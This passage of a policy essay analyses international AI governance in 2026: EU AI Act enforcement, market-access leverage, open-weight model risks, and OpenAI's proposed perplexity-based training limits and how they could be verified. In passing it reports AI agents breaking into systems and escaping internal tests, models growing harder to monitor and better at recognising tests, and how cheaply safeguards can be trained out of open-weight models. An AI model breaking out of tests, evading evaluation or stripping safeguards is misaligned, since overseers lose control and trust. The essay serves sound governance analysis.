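These are good reasons to be wary of binding rules without verification, but much weaker reasons to avoid shared testing. The United States helped found the testing network, and it promotes international agreements on AI when they suit its interests. On 15 November it held a ceremony for the San Francisco Declaration, in which several countries promised to protect the technology and infrastructure behind AI from theft and hostile acquisition. The State Department announced, "No nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence (The National, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). An American institute could likewise adopt a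 common test and publish its results in the Paris format without giving any foreign body authority over an American company.

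## Market access as a lever, and open-weight models beyond its reach

A government with no frontier developer in its country can't order one to let testers in, but it can ban domestic sales of models that no independent tester has examined. A foreign company will meet that condition if doing so costs less than losing the customers, so a government with a large market can influence developers abroad without a global treaty. The European Union's AI Act is the main example. This approach is much less effective for open-weight models, which people can download and run without buying anything from the developer.

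### What the EU asks of foreign developers

The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most foreign providers must appoint a representative inside the EU. Since August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment but left these duties in force.

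Providers of the most capable models have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce the serious risks it poses, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Its safety chapter requires a safety framework and, in most cases, outside evaluators. It also sets reporting deadlines. For example, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI took far longer to report the Medicare portal incident.

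Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the first list of signatories in August 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the law, and the Commission expects it to comply with the Code's three chapters in some other way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU.

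### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €50bn could face a fine of up to €1.5bn.

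So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. On 24 August, its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information, which covered their use of outside testers and how they monitor models after release. On 6 November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their agents' break-ins. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

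Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said on 9 November that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Some news reports nevertheless called the request for information an investigation. No fine or restriction appears to have followed by early December.

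The Commission can still do more than Australia could over the Medicare breach, because it can fine a company that withholds information or gives false answers. However, it can only ask about incidents it has heard of. Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, and that developers did not always know what their agents were doing.

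In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaigners and researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself, and to be willing to go further than asking questions, up to removing a model from the market.

### Models in testing, and harm outside Europe

The Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's break-ins happened during internal tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

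A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this broad reading could lead to the first court battles over the Act. Even if the Commission won, the Act would apply only once a model had escaped. The Code also calls for signatories to assess risks during development, but a developer that never meant to sell a model in Europe could use it internally for years without the Act applying.

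The Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU, so it also gives the Commission little reason to act on harm elsewhere. For example, an AI agent that shut down hospitals in Kenya might not break any European rule.

Kenyans may benefit anyway. When the EU's privacy law took effect, large American companies changed their policies well beyond Europe, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. The effect should be fairly strong for precautions built into a model, because training a separate version for Europe would be expensive, and weaker for those a company can apply in one place only, such as filtering users' requests or reporting incidents.

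A company can also choose not to offer its models in Europe. Meta's 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models did not give people or companies based in the EU the right to use them.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose to make market access part of an international system. It would work in five steps:

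1. Governments agree on minimum standards for regulating advanced AI.
2. A new International AI Organization checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. The organization certifies the countries that pass.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified ones.
5. They can also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

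The organization would certify countries because inspecting companies directly would expose their secrets to an international body, and possibly to rival governments. A developer would deal only with its own national regulator, but a small country without the necessary experts could ask the organization to inspect companies on its behalf.

The proposal also addresses a common weakness of sanctions, that each government would prefer to let others bear the cost of imposing them. Certification could require a country to enforce the trade ban. If Brazil, for example, kept importing from an uncertified country, it would lose its own certificate. But Trager and colleagues warn that this could make the system brittle, because if a few large markets left, others might follow.

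Trager and colleagues' example of a national rule shows how quickly such standards can become outdated. Regulators would license any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 had already taken about 20 times that many operations in 2023. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the threshold over time.

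### How far the comparison with aviation holds

This proposal is modeled on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it can't ground an aircraft. National authorities impose the penalties. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of the international standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the EU have related rules, so a country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

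Worldwide accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded the organization, to 23 in 2019, when airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. This is weak evidence that certification reduced accidents, because aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly.

Aviation is easier to control than AI because an airline has to land its aircraft at an airport, where officials can see it. AI services arrive over the internet, and a customs officer inspecting a car part can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

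The powerful countries also agree about aviation safety, but their interests in AI diverge. The United States helps enforce the aviation rules. If it refused to join a similar system for AI, the other members would have to give up most of the best models or make an exception for the country that produces them, and either choice could destroy the system.

Withholding chips would avoid some of these problems. Belfield suggests that only countries with certified AI rules should be able to import the most advanced chips. This would affect the development of all models, including those a company never sells. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, so the countries that control those steps would hold most of the power. An essay from the Geneva Graduate Institute describes a group of this kind, Pax Silica, which the United States leads. Membership depends on political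 alignment, so a country's access to chips may have little to do with how carefully it regulates AI.

### Could middle powers pool their markets?

In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed a way to use market access as a lever without needing the United States or China. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would set common conditions for access to their combined markets, including testing before release and independent audits. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises the plan, which also includes shared testing facilities and a common incident-reporting system. LaForge and Orr want these countries to agree on an agenda before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

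| | Aviation | EU AI Act | Trager and colleagues | LaForge and Orr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must meet the standard | Countries | Companies | Countries | Companies |
| Main penalty | Loss of routes | Fines or loss of the EU market | Loss of trade with members | Loss of the combined markets |
| Needs the United States | It is a main enforcer | No | In practice, yes | No |
| Status | Working | In force, largely untested | Proposal | Proposal |

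Countries could have more leverage over a developer if they set the same safety conditions together. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $100m a year in each of eight countries, and meeting the conditions would cost it $300m a year, whether one country sets them or all eight do. If only one country sets them, the developer does better to leave and lose $100m a year. If all eight do, leaving would cost it $800m a year, so it complies.

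The result changes if the developer is short of computing power and can sell the same service to other customers. If it could recover three-quarters of its lost profit that way, leaving would cost only $200m, and it would leave. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that a shortage of computing power and fears of misuse and copying could lead American developers to serve American buyers first. When Anthropic began a limited release of its Mythos model in April 2026, the first list of approved users included no company or government outside the United States.

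The United States can also cut off access to American models. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to the think tank Brookings. A country whose businesses rely on American models would hesitate to threaten the models' developers with a ban. The United States might also retaliate through trade. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory.

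Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks it is unrealistic for middle powers to seek leverage over American and Chinese developers. He would rather they worked on using AI well at home, which he considers neglected and within their power. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that an adviser at a June meeting in Ottawa had similar doubts about Canada acting alone, saying "nothing would happen" if its prime minister called for a pause in development. But the adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition.

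The leverage these countries need depends on what they ask for. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's first questions, and both have already promised to accept outside evaluators. A coalition that asked for test results and prompt incident reports would burden companies little. If it asked them to stop training more powerful models, they would have much more to gain by leaving the market.

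### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

A company that sells access to a closed model keeps the model on computers it controls, so it can look for misuse, close an account, fix a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the original file, but can't delete other people's copies or see what they do with them.

Safeguards are also easier to remove from open-weight models. Some are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, and people who run the model themselves can leave them out. Others come from training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Further training can undo this, usually for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build.

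Developers can make safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute found that small models trained this way resisted a good deal of later training on text about biological threats. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. The method is also likely to be less useful against hacking, which relies on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

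Market rules can affect an open-weight model before its release, if the developer wants to do business in that market, and can also affect the companies that distribute it. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Similar pressure on hosting sites and cloud companies could keep a dangerous open-weight model away from most businesses and casual users, but it would do little about a criminal gang that had already saved a copy.

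The least careful developer largely determines the risk from dangers such as cyberattacks, so it matters how far open-weight models are behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months that December. Models released in 2026 may have changed the gap, and it may be wider for dangerous skills than for general ability.

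If those estimates still hold, a hacking ability that first appeared in a closed model in January would be available for anyone to download between April and September. Strict rules for closed models would therefore give defenders several months to repair vulnerable software, but would not prevent the ability from spreading.

### What Chinese developers have promised

Many of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have mostly not joined the pledges that Western governments have organised. None signed the White House Accord or the Paris Call, though Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, and MiniMax and 01.AI did so later.

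In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. These promises resemble the American ones of 2023 and have similar weaknesses. They concentrate on good practice and don't commit a company to withhold a model's weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. Outsiders also have few ways to check whether the companies keep their promises.

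The Chinese government has more control over Chinese developers than foreign governments do. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their models and pass a security assessment that focuses heavily on political content. Beijing could add a test for dangerous hacking or biological abilities before a company publishes a model's weights. Foreign governments can ask for this, but they can't use their own market rules to impose it on a company that gives its model away.

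### The benefits of openness and the charge of protectionism

Open-weight models have large benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to an outside company. Researchers can study how the model works, and a university in Nairobi can adapt it to Kiswahili without the developer's permission. Users also keep their copies if a foreign government intervenes. The customers who lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June could have kept using a model they had downloaded.

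Restrictions on open-weight models would also help companies that sell closed ones, by removing free competitors. Similarly, foreign companies may suspect that European safety rules are meant to protect European developers. The open letter to EU leaders gives them some reason for this suspicion, since it argues that stricter enforcement would benefit European companies.

Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* argues more broadly against countries setting AI rules separately. If the rules differ, developers may have to build different versions of their systems, and the cost falls hardest on small firms. That is a good argument for common tests, which Trager and colleagues want, as do LaForge and Orr.

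International trade law already has a way to separate safety rules from protectionism. According to Trager and colleagues, the World Trade Organization considers how important a rule's purpose is, how much the rule contributes to that purpose, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. They think import controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass this test if they reduced the risk. But Brookings notes that the WTO's agreement on technical standards covers only goods, while many AI standards apply to services.

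By these criteria, requiring European, American and Chinese companies to pass the same test before selling a highly capable model would be fairly easy to defend. A ban on all Chinese open-weight models would be much harder to justify, because it would take cheap and mostly harmless tools away from schools and small businesses, while anyone determined to misuse a model could still get a copy.

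## Shared limits on development and how they could be checked

Rules on market access affect a model when a company wants to sell it. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a rule that would apply much earlier. Developers would agree on a limit and promise not to train models beyond it until they could better understand and monitor AI systems. The limit would also cover models that a company keeps for its own use, which the EU's AI Act largely does not cover. It would burden developers far more than testing models or reporting incidents, because they would have to hold off on building better models.

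### The score behind the proposal

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggests "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. To score the model, developers give it text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that came next.

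The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. It is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 1.39 for 25%. The average loss per token is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure, on average, as if choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures its models on a private collection of its own code. The last column below shows these scores as the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the right token.

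| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki argues that as this score falls, models gain important new abilities that nobody designed. GPT-4, for example, could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before it answers. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) gives some independent support for using the score. It found that perplexity predicted a model's behaviour better than its size or the computing power used to train it. But the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in response to Pachocki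 that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The score may show that a model is much better than the last one, but not whether it can attack a power grid.

OpenAI's scores have recently improved much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken more than two and a half years at the old rate but would take less than five months at the new one. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, but he thinks AI systems could speed up pretraining research dramatically as soon as 2027.

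In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change in these figures is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

### What Pachocki did not specify

Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not settle what developers would have to achieve before going further, how to measure it or who would verify it. His only example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad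 behaviour. He expects today's methods of checking models to become less reliable, partly because models are getting better at recognising tests.

It may be harder to agree on when to resume than on when to stop. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in a LessWrong forum comment on the proposal that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe. If he is right, developers would either stay at the limit indefinitely or go past it on weak evidence.

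Sam Altman backed the proposal, and Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he wants to discuss it under the White House Accord, whose six signatories agreed to develop common standards. Other developers have not published comparable scores, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* quotes Alexandr Wang of Meta, who wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control if AI systems improved themselves without constraint. The article says he called for urgent progress on safety and security but does not report any support for OpenAI's limit.

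*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman and Pachocki have both said a company should not let its safety depend on what its rivals do. This is a good principle, but it fits badly with the clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that lets the company adjust its safeguards when a competitor is careless. The principle also implies that OpenAI should keep its safeguards even if no other company agrees to the industry-wide limit.

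### How a common limit could treat equal models differently

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which affects their models' scores. The policy researcher David Manheim writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Anthropic's models would therefore have lower scores per token and look closer to any limit.

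Suppose developers have agreed not to go below a loss of 0.70 per token, and two models predict a 6,000-byte text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| Tokens | 1,300 | 1,500 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Crosses the limit of 0.70? | No | Yes |
| Loss per byte | 0.173 | 0.173 |

Model B would break the rule only because it divides the text into smaller pieces. Measuring loss per byte avoids this. OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that the company had not made a specific proposal and that such an adjustment was easy. He accepts that the proposal allows for an adjustment, but he thinks a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why its rule needs one. The same mistake would do more damage in a negotiation between the United States and China, where each side would be looking for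 signs of a trick.

Developers would also need to agree on the text used to test models. A model trained mostly on biology might score badly on OpenAI's code and still be dangerous. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a neutral organisation could assemble a shared test set fairly easily. It would have to keep the set private, because a company that knew the text could train a model to do badly on it.

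Companies normally want a good score, but a limit would give them a reason to want a bad one. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable. That trick would be obvious, so the real danger is a subtler version. Auditors might have to examine the training methods and data, then try to train the model to show its full abilities. Manheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

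### Progress a perplexity limit would miss

After pretraining, developers improve a model by training it further (for example, by rewarding it for solving problems), giving it tools and letting it reason for longer. None of this necessarily improves its pretraining score. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

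Larsen and colleagues want perplexity limits to be one part of a wider set of rules. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for developers to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That system could then help build more capable models without crossing the limits.

A limit also wouldn't stop companies from discovering better training methods and saving them for later. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, progress could suddenly jump. Someone could also steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on pretraining methods too, although it would be much harder to check what researchers are thinking about than what they are training.

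They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. A temporary delay would give safety researchers more time, and companies could improve a weak rule after adopting it. This is a fair argument if the first limit makes a second one easier to agree on, but not if companies use the first limit as a reason to reject anything stronger.

### Why companies may need governments

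American antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement not to build better models could be seen as such a restriction. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

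Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. AI companies could similarly use a safety agreement to protect their profits or put off expensive safeguards.

Governments can remove the legal risk without letting companies do whatever they want. Congress could set the limit by law, so companies would not need an agreement with one another. It could also protect an agreement that officials approve and supervise. As a precedent, the government used the Defense Production Act to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. But an American exemption would not protect companies from European competition law, so at least some governments would have to coordinate.

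National law could also bind American companies that refuse to join, but it would do little about Chinese developers or model weights published abroad. If the best open-weight models are still three to eight months behind, the United States might be able to hold its own developers at a limit for only about that long before foreign competitors caught up.

Companies will not want to show a rival their unreleased models and training methods. A government, or an organisation that several governments trust, could examine the models and methods and report only whether the company was keeping to the limit.

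### Ways to check a limit

Measuring a model's perplexity requires access to the model, whereas outsiders can estimate how much computing power a developer has by counting its chips. But computing power is a weaker indicator than perplexity of what a model can do, because better methods let developers get more from the same chips.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness in late 2026 |
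|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns advanced chips and where they should be | Smuggled, unregistered or secretly made chips | Companies have sales records, but there is no international registry |
| Data-centre reports and random checks | Large amounts of undeclared computing at known sites | Secret sites, and what the chips are computing | Proposed |
| Data-centre inspections | Missing chips or equipment that someone has tampered with | Sites that inspectors don't know about | Nuclear inspections offer a model, but AI has no equivalent |
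| Evaluators inside companies | Scores, training data and work done after pretraining | Projects the company hides from them | Promised by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Monitoring of models in use | Suspicious use of models on commercial services | Copies on private or government computers | Much of the technology exists, but not for use against a hostile state |

Belfield would begin by giving each advanced chip a unique number and keeping a register of owners. Random audits would then check whether the chips were at their registered locations. Data centres would report how they used their chips, and auditors could test these reports by sending calculations to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be running something its owner had not declared. The auditors would not see what the chip was computing, so the check would reveal few commercial secrets.

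Random checks can work even if auditors test very few chips. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly trains a model on 1% of them, which it has declared idle. At least 1% of the chips declared idle are then in use, so auditors who test 300 of these at random have at least a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding one. These checks cannot detect training on unregistered chips in a secret data centre.

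The largest data centres would be hard to hide. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a frontier training run could use five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. But his plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing huge amounts of computing power in one place. He accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if training methods improved greatly or developers learned to spread the work over many sites.

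A lasting limit would become harder to check as training methods improve. Suppose a model that crosses the limit needs 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. After two years, a secret project would need only about 11,000 chips, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites. Restricting research on training methods would be hard, but it would make the limit easier to check.

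Evaluators inside companies could run the perplexity test, read the training data and check whether a company was using later training to get around the limit, none of which can be done by counting chips. But inspectors checking compliance with a treaty would need the right to choose what they examine, whereas OpenAI made that choice for the researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack.

Inspectors would also have to monitor models in use, because running them with more computing power can improve their answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 methods for monitoring running models, verifying what they do or enforcing rules on them. It found that 15 already had some technology in commercial use, but that none of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, although a second person rated seven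 of the methods and agreed exactly on five.

These methods could already support a law that applies to a few cooperative American companies, but they could not yet give the US and Chinese governments enough confidence in each other's promises for either to stop training.

### Three proposals for governments

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would require strict oversight, including audits of the model and of the company's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would have the power to pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The present testing network has no such power and does not include China.

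One review found that existing proposals would begin oversight at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations, a 10,000-fold difference. The lowest threshold would have covered GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could do little more than write coherent paragraphs, while GPT-4 exceeded the highest.

Experts also disagree about whether the evidence should have to show that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher in the review, wants tests that would convince officials that a model is dangerous, such as a trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. When the evidence is unclear, as it often is, development would continue under the first approach and stop under the second, so this choice could matter more than the threshold.

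Belfield's alternative is an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would grow out of the existing testing network, then agree on safeguards, monitor whether countries followed them and eventually try out inspections. Like the IAEA, it would also help countries share the technology's benefits, which would give those without frontier developers a reason to join. He also proposes limits on chip exports to support the agency. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or even decades to build.

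The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to ban particular uses or behaviours of AI instead of setting a general limit on capability. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including Pachocki and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The organisers do not endorse any specific line, but their examples include bans on giving AI systems control over nuclear launches and on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

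| | Conditional treaty | International AI Agency | Red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments would restrict | Training above a threshold, unless the risk is acceptable | Frontier development without certified national rules | Particular uses and behaviours |
| Who would check | A network of safety institutes | A new agency | Not specified |
| Main sanction | A pause in development | Loss of access to advanced chips | "Robust enforcement", not specified |
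| Timetable | Some measures immediately | Years or decades | Agreement by the end of 2026 |

Governments will probably find red lines the easiest limits to accept, because a country can, for example, ban AI control of nuclear launches without slowing its companies down. The organisers say the United States and China have already agreed on that principle. Verifying such a ban would be much harder, since no country will let inspectors examine the software that controls its nuclear weapons.

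The campaign wanted an agreement with working enforcement by the end of 2026, but in early December that looked very unlikely. The Paris Call has no sanctions, and the United States and China had not published a definition of an AI incident, let alone a list of forbidden behaviours.

### Why Washington and Beijing might refuse

The Trump administration's fear of losing to China applies especially to a common limit, because it would hurt the leader first. If American developers reached the limit in January and Chinese developers in October, the United States would lose a nine-month lead while it waited. One reply is that the lead would matter less if both countries stopped at the same point, and that American companies could still use their larger supply of chips to serve more customers. This reply depends on reliable verification, because without it the United States would give up a known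 advantage in exchange for China's promise to stop there.

The Chinese government could see a limit proposed by an American company, while Washington restricts Chinese access to chips, as an attempt to keep China behind. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. The government's reluctance to open confidential models to inspectors would be another obstacle.

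The two objections point to different kinds of limit. A limit on models lets the country that is behind catch up, whereas a limit on chips tends to preserve the existing gap. Negotiators might therefore combine the two, for example by setting equal limits on models and agreeing on access to chips for ordinary use. A neutral test set and checks that don't reveal what a chip is computing would address part of Beijing's concern about secrecy. But neither government has much reason to offer such a bargain while it thinks it can win the race.

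### Concentrated power and secret defection

Some plans to limit AI would give a few people a great deal of power. Miotti and Wasil would allow only one international organisation to develop models above a second threshold. Whoever controlled that organisation would control the world's most capable AI. With a chip registry, governments would also know who owns powerful computers.

A limit does not require a single developer, though, and a registry could be restricted to large groups of the most advanced chips. Unrestricted competition could also concentrate power, because the first company to automate its own research might get so far ahead that competitors could never catch up. Governments can reduce the danger from inspectors by dividing authority among several countries and publishing decisions that don't expose secrets. They would find it much harder to divide control over a single laboratory's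 models.

The other fear is that a government will sign and then cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. Inspections can also miss cheating. The IAEA regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s but did not discover Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments later agreed on rules that gave the agency more access to undeclared sites.

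Imperfect verification can still discourage cheating. If a government values a secret breakthrough at 10 and expects to lose 20 if caught, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught is below one-third. But if it thinks the breakthrough would give it a decisive advantage worth 1,000, the chance would have to be above 98% to deter cheating. Believing that a breakthrough would be decisive can therefore make a government more tempted to cheat, even as it makes a limit seem urgent.

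Other countries could reduce the reward for cheating by being ready to resume training. If inspectors found a secret project, developers elsewhere could start training again with the methods they had discovered during the pause. The unused progress that worries Larsen and colleagues would act as a deterrent. This would work only if inspectors found the project before it succeeded, and a false alarm could restart the race.

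### When a limit would belong to the minimum

A limit on development would belong to minimal cooperation only if a model could be dangerous before release, no developer could reliably contain that danger, and companies or countries would continue unless their rivals also stopped. Weaker measures, such as a warning or a sales ban, would then come too late. A limit would be an excessive response to a late warning or a badly supervised test, because better monitoring, access for evaluators and reporting deadlines would address those problems with far fewer drawbacks.

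Pachocki's argument implies that this situation may be close, but a falling perplexity score alone can't establish that it is. Governments could prepare before settling the question by agreeing on a score per byte, asking developers to publish it, starting to register chips and giving evaluators more access. They could also agree in advance on what evidence would trigger a limit and what would end it. This is the most useful part of Scholefield and colleagues' conditional approach. None of these steps would commit anyone to stopping, and most would be useful even if governments never imposed a limit.

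An international inspectorate might take years to build, while OpenAI's models could go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months if its recent rate of progress continued. An early limit would therefore probably have to start with American developers, under American law, and could last only as long as the US government was willing to risk the country's lead.
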